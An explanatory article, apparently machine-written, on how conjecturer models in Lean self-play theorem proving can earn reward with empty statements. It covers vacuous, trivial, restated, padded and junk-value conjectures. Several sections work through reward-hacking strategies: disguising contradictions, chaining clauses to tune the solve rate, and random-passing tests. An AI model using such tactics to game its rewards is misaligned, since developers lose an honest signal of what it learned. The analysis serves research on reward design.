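# Empty conjectures in self-play theorem proving: vacuous, trivial and restated statements that earn reward

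## What does a proof checker certify in a self-play loop, and what does it leave unchecked?

Self-play theorem proving trains language models to write mathematical proofs. One model, the conjecturer, writes statements in a formal language, and another, the prover, tries to prove them. A proof checker, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. It marks each attempt, and both models learn from the marks.

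People can read almost none of what these loops produce. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs in a single Lean training run. The method therefore relies heavily on the checker, which tests only the proofs. A conjecturer can earn reward with an empty conjecture, a provable statement with little or no mathematical content of its own, even when every proof is correct.

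### The parts of a formal statement

The statement of the following theorem comes from LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 Lean statements that Dong and Ma used for training. The last line is one of many proofs that would work.

```
theorem lean_workbook_36081 (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1) :
    1 + x^2 ≤ (1 + x)^2 := by
  nlinarith [hx.1]
```

The theorem's name comes first, followed by a variable `x` with its type, the real numbers, and a hypothesis `hx` that x lies between 0 and 1. The conclusion follows the colon and completes the statement. The proof begins after `:= by` and consists of tactics, which are commands that build a proof or part of one. This proof needs only one tactic, `nlinarith`, which looks for a proof of an inequality by combining inequalities already available. `hx.1` supplies the first half of the hypothesis, 0 ≤ x. On paper, the proof is that (1 + x)² equals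 1 + 2x + x², which exceeds the left-hand side by 2x, and 2x is not negative.

Lean checks the statement and the proof separately. It first checks that the statement is well formed, meaning that every name in it is defined and the types match. A well-formed statement can still be false. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This statement compiles, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample, and no proof of the statement will compile.

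The proof then goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that only checks proofs. Tactics can be long, complicated programs, but each must output a complete proof in Lean's core language, which the kernel checks. The Lean Language Reference explains that a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the whole system.

### What acceptance means

If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the hypotheses, given the definitions in the imported libraries and the axioms that the proof uses. A proof may rely on a gap marked with the keyword `sorry` or on an added axiom, but a single command lists all the axioms behind a theorem, and a legitimate, complete proof normally uses only Lean's three standard ones. The guarantee also depends on the kernel being correct. The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describe a bug, fixed in July 2026,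 that let a malicious program get a proof of any theorem accepted, including a proof of "False". Empty conjectures are a separate problem, because their proofs are valid and even a perfect kernel should accept them.

Acceptance by the checker doesn't settle what a statement means or whether it is worth proving. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". Small changes to the theorem above show how much this leaves unchecked.

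Suppose `hx` were `1 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 0`, which no real number satisfies. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of the original conclusion, of its negation, or of 0 = 1. The kernel checks that the proof derives the conclusion from the hypotheses, but it doesn't check whether any value of x satisfies them.

If the conjecturer copies an existing theorem and renames `x` to `y`, the old proof still works after the same renaming. The proof checker does not check whether an equivalent theorem already exists in a library or in recent training data.

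Even the original theorem has a condition, x ≤ 1, that its proof never uses, and the inequality holds for every non-negative x. A mathematician would probably delete the condition. Lean accepts the theorem with or without it, because neither the rules of logic nor the kernel tests whether anyone would want the statement. Verifying a solution also does not establish how much a prover would gain from practising on the task, as *CompassPlay* (2026) points out for self-play in general.

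In ordinary use of Lean, people cover this gap by reading the statement. The strictest procedure in the Lean reference manual also depends on this, because it compares a submitted solution against a "challenge" file, written in a trusted environment, that contains the statement without a proof. Reading the statement can be hard work. Xena describes a machine-generated formalization of the classification of finite simple groups in which the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Statements in self-play are usually far shorter, but there are millions of them, and they are written by a model that is still in training, so there is no trusted version to compare a solution against.

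### One round of self-play

"Self-play" comes from game-playing programs, which improve by playing against themselves. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, point to a difference between mathematics and board games. Go and chess have a fixed starting position and rules that determine who has won. In mathematics, the rules determine whether a proof is correct, but not which statement to work on. In self-play theorem proving, the conjecturer chooses the statement.

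Systems differ in detail. A typical round goes as follows.

1. The training program picks a seed, an existing statement that will serve as the starting point for a new one. Dong and Ma take seeds that the prover has already proved, and show the conjecturer the proof and a lemma from it. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, take them from the targets, the fixed set of statements that the whole run is meant to solve, and use only those still unsolved. Poesia and colleagues do without seeds and start from the axioms of a small mathematical theory.

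2. The conjecturer writes a new statement. From the theorem above, Dong and Ma's conjecturer produced the claim that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for x between 0 and 1 and every whole number n ≥ 1. This is more general than the seed and harder to prove, though similar algebra works. Dong and Ma picked it by hand as a good example, so it illustrates the aim and not the average.

3. The prover samples k independent attempts at a proof. Dong and Ma use k = 32, Bailey and colleagues k = 8. The prover also works on statements from the existing dataset in the same round.

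4. The checker marks each attempt 1 if it accepts the proof and 0 if it does not. The average of the marks is the solve rate:

   s = (number of accepted attempts) / k

5. The training program updates both models. The prover learns from its accepted proofs, mostly those of statements that it solves at most half of the time. The conjecturer learns to write more statements like the ones that earned reward, which usually means those with a low solve rate above zero.

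The conjecturer and the prover are less opposed than two chess players. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, describe their roles as asymmetric but cooperative, with the conjecturer supplying a curriculum for the prover. In the systems of Dong and Ma and of Bailey and colleagues, a conjecture that the prover fails to prove on every attempt earns the conjecturer no reward and gives the prover no correct proof to learn from. Poesia and colleagues use such conjectures by replacing the goal of a failed proof search with a statement that the search did prove, which yields new training examples for both roles.

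This design relies heavily on the solve rate, s, which is a rough measure. Chen and Li define a prover's success rate on a theorem as the probability that it generates a correct proof, and s estimates that probability from a small sample. With eight attempts, s can take only nine values. If the prover's true chance of success on a statement is 5 per cent, all eight attempts will fail about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and the statement will look impossible. The solve rate also depends on the prover and its stage of training, so the same statement may have s = 0.125 this week and s = 1 after more training. A low s can also have many causes, including a deep idea in the proof or a tedious calculation.

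### Why build such a loop?

One motive for self-play is that formal mathematics takes expert labour to write and is scarce compared with the text and code on which language models normally train. Poesia and colleagues mention a collection from the libraries of five proof assistants that came to about 500 megabytes, against terabytes of Python code on GitHub. The shortage is less severe now than in 2024. Mathlib, the main Lean library, holds nearly 300,000 theorems according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), and machines can now turn whole textbooks into formal mathematics. However, a larger stock of known theorems does not guarantee a supply of statements that are slightly too hard for a particular prover.

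The other motive for self-play is the problem of sparse rewards, which more formal text alone does not solve. A prover learns from correct proofs, and on hard statements it finds almost none. At one checkpoint in their Isabelle experiments, Dong and Ma counted 131 correct proofs among 2.5 million attempts at statements that the prover had not yet solved. The training method learns nothing from failed attempts, so nearly all of that computation contributed nothing to training. If a conjecturer can supply statements of intermediate difficulty, the prover gets correct proofs to learn from and may eventually prove the targets. This assumes that the intermediate statements exercise skills that the targets require, which the checker does not test.

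### Autoformalization

Much of the evidence about empty statements comes from autoformalization, a related activity in which AI translates the informal mathematics of papers and textbooks into formal mathematics. Autoformalization has advanced quickly. Hales reports that Anthropic's autoformalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

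Formalization covers tasks of unequal difficulty, as *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains. Sometimes a correct formal statement already exists, and the machine only has to turn an informal proof into a formal one. Lean can then check whether the result is a valid proof of that statement. In other cases the machine must also translate the definitions and statements, so it may prove something other than what the source claims even if the code compiles. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) requires the Lean translation of a single statement to compile, leave the proof open, and express the same mathematical claim as the original. Lean can confirm that the code compiles, but a human or machine reader has to judge whether the claim is the same.

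Translation has a known failure in which a misplaced quantifier or a badly chosen definition turns a serious theorem into one that is vacuously or trivially true. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes the instructions for a translating model, which put statements that are "semantically wrong, vacuous, or trivially true" at the top of the list of failures to avoid. That ranking is practical advice and isn't based on a count of failures.

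Autoformalization also affects self-play directly, because the seeds and targets often come from machine-translated datasets. LeanWorkbook is one, and so is the source of the 3,323 targets that Bailey and colleagues use. Errors in such data frequently make statements unprovable rather than empty. Dong and Ma examined 20 randomly chosen LeanWorkbook statements that their prover had not proved. They judged 16 to be accurate translations but only 7 to be provable, partly because some of the informal originals lacked a necessary assumption. Unprovable statements waste computation but add no proofs to the training data, whereas nothing in the basic loop keeps out empty statements, since they have proofs.

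Findings about translation need some care when applied to self-play. A reader can judge whether a translated statement is faithful by comparing it with the original. A conjecture has no original, so faithfulness doesn't apply, but a reader can still check whether it is contradictory, familiar or pointlessly complicated.

### Specification gaming

In AI safety, specification gaming is "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*).

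In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained to maximize the score. It found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the course, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

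The boat earned its points within the rules of the game, without tampering or a software fault. Similarly, when a conjecturer earns reward for empty statements, the proofs are valid and the solve rates are real. Krakovna and colleagues trace such behaviour to a mistake in specifying the task, not a flaw in the learning algorithm. In self-play, the designers want statements that teach the prover something, but they measure how often the prover succeeds.

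Empty conjectures count as gaming when they become more common in training because they score well. A language model may also write a contradictory hypothesis by accident before it has received any reward, and so may a translating model. Evidence of gaming has to come from the training run, for example from the share of empty statements at successive iterations.

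## In what ways can a proved statement say nothing?

Counting the empty conjectures in a training run requires a definition of "empty". The main kinds overlap, and most of the definitions depend on a library of known theorems and a limit on how much work a proof may take.

### Contradictory hypotheses

A statement is vacuous if its hypotheses together prove `False`, Lean's name for a proposition that can never hold. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of five Lean benchmarks, give a minimal case in which an integer is both negative and positive. Here it is with an arbitrary conclusion:

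```
theorem vac (x : ℤ) (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : x > 0) : x = 17 := by omega
```

The tactic `omega`, which handles linear arithmetic on integers, derives a contradiction from `h1` and `h2`. The same proof works with 18 in place of 17.

In practice the contradiction is usually harder to see. An early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, included a theorem about an infinite periodic word whose shortest period is N. The Lean version had the hypothesis that no natural number N′ below N is a period of the word. But 0 is a natural number, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so no word satisfies the hypothesis. Requiring 0 < N′ fixes the statement.

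In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) describe a case that is much harder to spot, from a formalization of a handbook of mathematical functions. The handbook lists certain complex zeros of the Fresnel integral in order of absolute value. The Lean version assumed a list of the same zeros in order of increasing real part. No such list can exist, because some of these zeros have positive real parts as close to 0 as one likes, so none can come first. Language models compared the translation with its source and judged it faithful.

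The definition needs one exception. Lean treats "not P" as "P implies `False`", so a theorem that something is impossible naturally has contradictory hypotheses. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, can be stated as deriving `False` from positive a, b and c, an exponent n ≥ 3 and the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and the contradiction is exactly what has to be proved. Proofs by contradiction also legitimately use inconsistent assumptions. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026), a method for comparing formal statements, makes this exception in its check. It rejects a proof that derives `False` from its context and then concludes something else, but it allows a refutation inside a negation. "Vacuous" should therefore apply only where the conclusion claims something beyond the contradiction.

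Vacuous statements can be hard to prove. If the conclusion of Fermat's Last Theorem were "a = 17" instead of `False`, the statement would be vacuous but just as hard to prove. Doubling a, b and c in any solution gives another solution, and a and 2a cannot both be 17, so the original theorem would follow quickly from the altered one.

A few statements fall just outside the definition. Ammanamanchi and Biderman's audit lists as contradictory a benchmark problem about a strictly increasing sequence a₀, …, aₙ with aₙ = a₀. The problem as printed there allows n = 0, so the hypotheses do not prove `False`, but only one-term sequences satisfy them.

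### Instances of known lemmas

```
theorem inst (x y : ℝ) : 0 ≤ (x^3 - 7*x*y + 2)^2 := sq_nonneg _
```

`sq_nonneg` is Mathlib's lemma that the square of a real number is never negative, and Lean fills in the number for the underscore. The theorem is only an instance of this lemma, with a complicated-looking expression as the number.

A statement is trivial relative to a library and a proof budget if the library yields a proof within that budget. The budget might be a single lemma, or a fixed list of tactics with a time limit. The LeanWorkbook theorem 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² is trivial if the budget includes a call to `nlinarith` with a hint, but perhaps not otherwise. A statement can also become trivial when the library grows. Once a library contains Fermat's Last Theorem, the case n = 7 takes one line, although that case is not shallow.

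In training, "trivial" often means easy for the particular prover. Dong and Ma call a proof trivial if their prover solves the statement at least half of the time. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) drops training examples that the model proved more than three times in a preliminary test. A statement can be trivial for the library but hard for the prover if its one-line proof depends on an obscure lemma that the prover has never learned to cite.

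### Copies, and why sameness needs a budget

```
theorem copy (y : ℝ) (h0 : 0 ≤ y) (h1 : y ≤ 1) :
    (1 + y)^2 ≥ 1 + y^2 := lean_workbook_36081 y ⟨h0, h1⟩
```

This theorem renames the variable of the LeanWorkbook statement, splits its hypothesis in two and writes the inequality the other way round. Its proof only cites the original, and the original follows from the copy just as quickly. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) lists other changes in presentation that don't affect the mathematics, such as swapping the two sides of an equation or reordering statements joined by "and".

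Logical equivalence might seem the obvious test for a copy, but it accepts far too much. Li and Ammanamanchi's example is a pair of facts that have nothing to do with each other:

```
example : Nat.Prime 5 ↔ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
  ⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => by norm_num⟩
```

The double arrow means that each side implies the other. Each `fun _ =>` assumes one side, ignores it, and proves the other side from the library. The same method works for any two theorems. In self-play, every conjecture that earns reward has a proof, so this test would count all of them as copies of each other and of every theorem in Mathlib.

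Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, describe what mathematicians usually mean by equivalent theorems: each follows from the other more easily than from scratch. They add that "easy" and "from scratch" are subjective. A budget makes the idea definite, though the choice of budget remains a judgement. Write c(Q) for the size of the shortest proof of Q from the library, and c(Q | P) for the size of the shortest proof that may also cite P. Then P and Q are restatements of each other at budget b if

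c(Q | P) ≤ b and c(P | Q) ≤ b, while c(P) > b and c(Q) > b.

The last two conditions matter because a proof that may cite P does not have to use it. Without them, 2 + 2 = 4 and 3 + 3 = 6 would count as restatements of each other at any budget large enough to prove both. When both statements are that easy to prove, their closeness has to be judged another way, for example by comparing their form.

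The problem grows as provers improve. Li and colleagues gave a language model 104 pairs of statements classed as different in their review. When the prompt did not restrict the proof method, the model wrote proofs that each statement implies the other for 45 of the pairs, and these proofs compiled.

Under budgeted sameness, P can restate Q and Q can restate R without P restating R, because the route from P to R may take up to about 2b, which is over the budget. Enough small changes can therefore lead to a different theorem. Blass and Gurevich give an example of the same drift in algorithms, in which adjusting one parameter a little at a time turns mergesort into insertion sort (both standard ways of sorting a list) with no obvious point at which the algorithm changes.

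One alternative is to limit the kinds of step in the proof instead of its size. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) uses a fixed set of tactics, and *ProofBridge* (2025) acknowledges that equivalence depends on which tactics are permitted. Li and Ammanamanchi's method permits four kinds of step: logical rearrangement, rewriting with the library's own equations and equivalences, changing variables, and certain ways of weakening a statement. Two statements count as the same if chains of these steps lead from each to the other. The chains can have any length, so this relation avoids drift. Unrelated content can still get in, because a rewriting rule may have side conditions that must be proved from the library. The programs that implement the method restrict such rewrites further.

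Reverse mathematics, a branch of logic that studies which axioms a theorem needs, avoids the trick with discarded assumptions in another way, by proving equivalences from axioms too weak to prove the theorems themselves. But these proofs can be long and difficult, and they often connect theorems from distant fields, so this notion of equivalence is much too broad for finding copies.

Chen and Li measure how close two theorems are by difficulty alone. In their theory, two theorems can be neighbours only if each prover in a given class succeeds on both about equally often. Two unrelated facts that every prover finds easy would meet this condition, but a theorem and its renamed copy might not if some provers depend on familiar names.

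### Padded goals

```
theorem padded (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1) :
    1 + x^2 ≤ (1 + x)^2 ∧ 0 ≤ (x - 3)^2 ∧ x*(x + 1) = x^2 + x :=
  ⟨lean_workbook_36081 x hx, sq_nonneg _, by ring⟩
```

The symbol ∧ means "and". The first clause is the LeanWorkbook theorem, the second is another square, and the third is a multiplication that the algebra tactic `ring` checks. A prover has to prove all three clauses, so it has more chances to fail, but the extra clauses contain no new idea.

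"No new idea" has no exact formal definition. As a workable approximation, a statement is padded if it has a short proof from a simpler core statement and pieces that are trivial on their own. A padded statement can also be a restatement of its core under the definition of restatement above, since the core is one of its clauses and proving the whole statement from the core takes little extra work.

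Restricting the permitted proof steps makes the test of equivalence stricter. Li and Ammanamanchi compare "every natural number is at least 0" with the same claim joined to "every natural number equals itself". The two can be proved equivalent using the library, but the permitted steps cannot derive the longer statement from the shorter one without the library's rewriting rules. By that standard, an added claim counts as new content even when it is obvious. This is sensible for judging translations, since a translator should not add claims, but it is less helpful for screening conjectures, because a conjecturer could disguise a copy by adding "and x = x".

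Joining clauses is not always padding. An "if and only if" theorem joins two implications, and sometimes one is hard and the other easy. How often conjecturers produce padding during training is a separate empirical question.

### Undefined expressions

In ordinary mathematics, 1/0 has no value. A Lean function must return something for every input of the right type, so the library assigns default values, which Lean users often call junk values. Lean's documentation gives 0 as the result of dividing by 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0, according to The Lean Language Reference. The remainder when a number is divided by 0 is the number itself, according to the documentation text on LeanSearch, a search site for Lean's libraries. The square root of a negative real number is 0.

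These conventions make some peculiar theorems provable:

```
theorem conv1 (x : ℝ) : x / (x - x) = 0 := by simp
theorem conv2 : (5 - 7 + 7 : ℕ) = 7 := rfl
```

The first statement divides by zero for every x. In the second, 5 − 7 gives 0, so adding 7 gives 7, whereas integer arithmetic would give 5. A statement is true only by convention if adding the conditions that a textbook would require makes its hypotheses contradictory. Here those conditions are x − x ≠ 0 and 7 ≤ 5.

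Many good theorems use default values harmlessly. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), a record of discussions among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c as the standard example. When c = 0, both sides take the default value 0, so the theorem doesn't need to assume that c is nonzero. The theorem isn't empty, because it is still an ordinary rule of arithmetic when c is nonzero.

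Default values can also reverse a statement. A problem in the benchmark FormalMATH compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole numbers a and b. In ordinary arithmetic, M = {2, 5, 10, …} and N = {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so M lies inside N, as the problem claims. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction stops at 0. For b = 1, 2 and 3, b² − 4b therefore becomes 0 and the whole expression equals 5, so N no longer contains 1 or 2. This makes the claim false, and a prover could prove that N lies strictly inside M.

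Ammanamanchi and colleagues counted 1,518 warnings about possible division by zero and 796 about natural-number subtraction across 13 versions of the five benchmarks. The warnings are not confirmed errors, and the versions overlap. They labelled 55 warnings from one benchmark by hand, including some about functions such as square roots, and judged 42 to be real problems. *Seed-Prover 1.5* analyses junk values when it scores proposed lemmas. Neither source measures how often a self-play conjecturer exploits junk values.

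### A weakened consequence from a trained conjecturer

A statement Q is a weakened consequence of P if Q has a short proof from P but P has no comparably short proof from Q. Typical ways to weaken a theorem are to drop one part of an "and", add an alternative with "or", or add a hypothesis. An instance of a general lemma is usually a weakened consequence too, since the lemma rarely follows easily from the special case.

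Dong and Ma published an example from the last iteration of their Lean run. The seed and the conjecture, without proofs, are:

```
theorem lean_workbook_54038 (n : ℕ) (k : ℕ) (hn : 2 ≤ n) :
    n - 1 ∣ n^k - 1

theorem lean_workbook_54038' (x : ℕ) (n : ℕ) (hn : 1 < n) :
    (x^n - 1) % (x - 1) ≤ 1
```

The seed states that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1. The conjecture renames the base to x and the exponent to n, and claims that the remainder of xⁿ − 1 on division by x − 1 is at most 1. The remainder is in fact always 0. For x ≥ 2 this follows from the factorization

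xⁿ − 1 = (x − 1)(xⁿ⁻¹ + xⁿ⁻² + … + x + 1).

The seed requires its base to be at least 2, but the conjecture requires only that the exponent be at least 2. That lets in x = 0 and x = 1, where the divisor is 0 and the answer depends on Lean's conventions. With n = 3 the values are:

| x | x³ − 1 in Lean | x − 1 in Lean | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
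| 3 | 26 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 63 | 3 | 0 |

At x = 0, both subtractions give 0 because Lean's natural-number subtraction stops at 0. At x = 1, both equal 0 in ordinary arithmetic. In both cases, Lean then computes the remainder of 0 divided by 0, which it defines as 0. The same happens for every other n > 1.

"At most 1" can therefore become "equal to 0". The hypothesis `1 < n` can also be dropped, since the first number is 0 when n = 0, and the two numbers are equal when n = 1. The stronger theorem implies the conjecture in one step, because 0 ≤ 1. Deriving the stronger theorem from the conjecture takes more work, because the conjecture alone allows a remainder of 1, and the simplest way to rule that out is to use the factorization again.

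The conjecture is best described as a weakened consequence of the seed, with some convention-dependent cases attached. It has ordinary content for every x ≥ 2, so it isn't true only by convention. It also isn't a pure copy, because proving it from the seed requires turning divisibility into a remainder and handling two extra cases. Dong and Ma call it "somewhat unusual", note that the inequality is not tight, and doubt that it would appear in any dataset. This is another of their hand-picked examples, so it doesn't show how often a trained conjecturer writes such statements.

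### Useful variants

Dong and Ma included the remainder conjecture to illustrate quality. They suggest that it may help the model connect techniques from algebra and number theory. They also compare conjectures in general to the exercises mathematicians learn from, which are often variants of known results.

Some evidence suggests that conjectures help a prover overall. Dong and Ma retrained their final model on both conjectures and solved LeanWorkbook statements. With 128 attempts per problem, it scored about 2 to 3 per cent higher on two benchmarks than after retraining on the LeanWorkbook statements alone. This comparison doesn't separate variants from more original conjectures, so the empty ones may have added to the gain, had no effect, or reduced it.

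Easy statements are most worth training on when the prover still fails to prove them. An instance of a known lemma can teach the prover to recognize where the lemma applies, which is a large part of proving anything in Lean. A copy with renamed variables can teach it to ignore variable names. A vacuous statement gives practice in finding contradictions, which provers need to do to dismiss impossible cases in a proof. But the benefit should shrink quickly with repetition, and thousands of near-identical statements use computation that could have gone to something else.

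Short proofs are also normal in good mathematics. Mei and Douglas ran a check for vacuous and trivial statements on 617 statements from research-level formalization projects. It flagged 12, but expert review found that 8 of those were false alarms. Mei and Douglas want future versions of the check to separate statements with contradictory assumptions or missing content from legitimate identities that hold by definition and statements with routine proofs. A conjecturer that avoided every statement with a one-line proof would miss many of the small lemmas that a library depends on.

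## Why does a reward for hard but provable statements pay for empty ones?

An empty conjecture can be hard to prove, and difficulty is usually what earns the conjecturer its reward. A difficulty reward rises as the solve rate s falls, and is zero if no attempt succeeds. The simplest version is

R = 1 − s for 0 < s < 1, and R = 0 for s = 0 or s = 1.

*CompassPlay* compares several rewards, including this formula on its own. Bailey and colleagues multiply the formula by a quality score from a guide model. They also set the reward to zero for the 30 per cent of conjectures in each batch that the prover solves most often.

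Similar formulas appear outside mathematics. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to both plant and repair software bugs. The reward for planting a valid bug is 1 − 1.8s if some repair attempts succeed and others fail, and −0.8 if all succeed or all fail. This equals 1.8R − 0.8, so it ranks tasks in the same order as R. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tries a reward of 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The change reduced final validation accuracy by 2 per cent.

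Wei and colleagues adapted their formula from *Absolute Zero* (2025), which defines a task's "learnability" as the model's expected improvement from training on it. This improvement is close to what the designers of self-play want to reward. The solve rate is a substitute that is easier to compute, and apart from the guide score, it is the only property of a statement that affects any of these rewards.

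### The reward with eight attempts

Suppose the prover makes eight attempts at each of four conjectures:

- an honest lemma, which it proves twice
- a statement with an obvious contradiction in its hypotheses, such as x < 0 and x > 0, which it proves seven times
- a statement with a well-hidden contradiction, which it proves once
- a plain instance of a library lemma, which it proves every time.

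| Conjecture | s | Reward 1 − s | Reward peaking at s = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest lemma | 2/8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Obvious contradiction | 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Well-hidden contradiction | 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| Plain library instance | 8/8 | 0 | 0 |

The success counts are assumed, to illustrate the formulas. With these counts, 1 − s discourages obviously empty statements, since the library instance earns nothing and the obvious contradiction very little. But the hidden contradiction earns 0.875, more than the honest lemma. An honest lemma that the prover proved only once would earn the same, because the formula has no term for content.

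Solve-rate rules therefore screen out obviously empty statements but reward those whose emptiness is disguised. This is an inference from the formulas about what a conjecturer could earn, and a particular conjecturer may never learn to write such statements.

Changing the shape of the reward doesn't remove the problem. The version that peaks at a solve rate (s) of one half gives only 0.25 to a contradiction that the prover finds once in eight attempts, but the maximum of 1 to one it finds four times. Bailey and colleagues' 30 per cent cut removes the easiest conjectures in a batch, whatever their content. If seven conjectures in ten have s = 1/8 and the rest are easier, a genuine lemma with s = 1/4 gets no reward.

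The conjecturer can't set s exactly, because s is an average over random attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average of 1 − s is 1 − p. However, when all k attempts fail, the reward is 0 instead of 1, and this happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The expected reward is therefore

E(p) = 1 − p − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For k = 8, this peaks at about 0.65 when p ≈ 0.26. Wei and colleagues plot the equivalent curve for their own reward and put its peak at around 0.2.

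A contradiction that the prover finds on 99 per cent of attempts has an expected reward of 0.01. If the conjecturer disguises it so that the prover finds it on about a quarter of attempts, the expected reward rises to 0.65. If the conjecturer disguises it so well that the prover finds it on only 1 per cent of attempts, all eight attempts usually fail and the expected reward falls to 0.07.

### The two rules in STP

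The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) of Dong and Ma uses a cut-off instead of a sliding scale. It keeps a conjecture only if the solve rate is above 0 and at most 1/4 and an accepted proof uses the lemma supplied from the seed's proof. Another filter removes some complicated goals based on the ratio of proof length to statement length. The conjecturer then learns to reproduce the remaining conjectures.

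With STP's 32 attempts, the solve-rate rule requires between one and eight accepted proofs. This excludes most empty statements whose contradiction is easy to find, but admits many whose contradiction is harder to find. If the prover finds the contradiction with probability one half on each attempt, the statement has about a 0.35 per cent chance of qualifying. If the probability is one in eight, the chance is about 97 per cent.

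The lemma rule ties the conjecture to the seed, since both proofs must use the same lemma. It excludes some empty statements. For example, if the supplied lemma is about prime numbers, a proof that simply combines x < 0 with x > 0 has no use for it. But a conjecturer can also build a contradiction around the lemma. One of Dong and Ma's sample prompts supplies `sq_nonneg`, the lemma that squares are never negative. The following statement, made up for illustration, is vacuous, and its proof uses that lemma three times:

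```
theorem hidden (a b c : ℝ)
    (h : a^2 + b^2 + c^2 < a*b + b*c + c*a) : a = 17 := by
  exfalso
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b), sq_nonneg (b - c), sq_nonneg (c - a)]
```

The command `exfalso` replaces the goal with `False`. The squares of a − b, b − c and c − a add up to twice the left-hand side of `h` minus twice the right-hand side. This total can't be negative, so `h` can't hold. A capable prover would probably find this contradiction often enough for the solve-rate rule to remove the statement. With longer expressions in place of a, b and c, the same contradiction would be harder to find.

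Instances of the supplied lemma pass the lemma rule even more easily, because the shortest proof of an instance just cites the lemma. Only the solve-rate rule can then remove them, and it fails when the expression is so complicated that the prover rarely recognizes the pattern.

The lemma rule doesn't always restrict the conjecturer, because for each seed proof there is a 50 per cent chance that the program also considers a prompt whose lemma is the trivial statement `True`. Dong and Ma also limit each lemma to a tenth of the prompts, because a few, including `sq_nonneg`, appeared much more often than others. This limit spreads the conjectures over more lemmas but doesn't test whether a conjecture adds anything to its lemma.

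### Why emptiness may be the easier route

The formulas give a genuine lemma and an empty statement the same reward if they have the same solve rate. Any bias towards empty statements must therefore come from something else, most likely from how hard each kind is to write.

An honest conjecture earns nothing if it is false. In Dong and Ma's Isabelle run, the prover proved at least 47 per cent of the conjectures, so up to about half earned no reward because they were false or too hard. Poesia and colleagues, whose conjecturer starts with no knowledge of mathematics, report that the prover proved only about 10 to 20 per cent of the conjectures in each initial batch. A conjecturer that starts from a contradiction or a known lemma and disguises it doesn't risk writing a false statement. Suppose both methods produce statements with p ≈ 0.26 when they work, but half of the honest attempts are false.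 The honest method then earns about 0.33 on average, and the disguised method 0.65.

This comparison leaves out that hiding a contradiction at just the right depth takes some skill. A conjecturer with a true seed in its prompt can also lower its risk legitimately, by varying the seed slightly. The balance between these routes has to be measured and probably differs from one model to another.

The difficulty of empty statements can also be easy to adjust. Wei and colleagues describe a "tunnel-vision" challenger that adjusts only one parameter of its tasks. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the challenger can lengthen the numbers until the solve rate reaches its target. It can also chain together several tasks of medium difficulty and require the solver to complete them all.

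The second method carries over directly to Lean, where a conjecturer can join clauses with "and". Suppose the prover proves each clause with probability 0.8, and its successes on different clauses are independent. It then proves a six-clause statement with probability 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, almost exactly the value of p that maximizes the expected reward. If training raises the prover's success on each clause to 0.9, the conjecturer can bring the probability back to about 0.25 by using thirteen clauses, which keeps its reward up without any new mathematics. Poesia and colleagues acknowledge a similar tendency in their own system, which most often found harder conjectures by making the statements longer and more complicated.

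Wei and colleagues also describe a stronger strategy, in which the challenger writes a software test that passes at random with whatever probability maximizes its reward. If the rules forbid randomness, the test can compute a pseudo-random number from the text of the solution. The solver can't improve at such a task, because the outcome doesn't depend on the quality of its work. Lean rules out this trick, because the challenger fixes the statement before the proof arrives, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on chance or on a number computed from its text.

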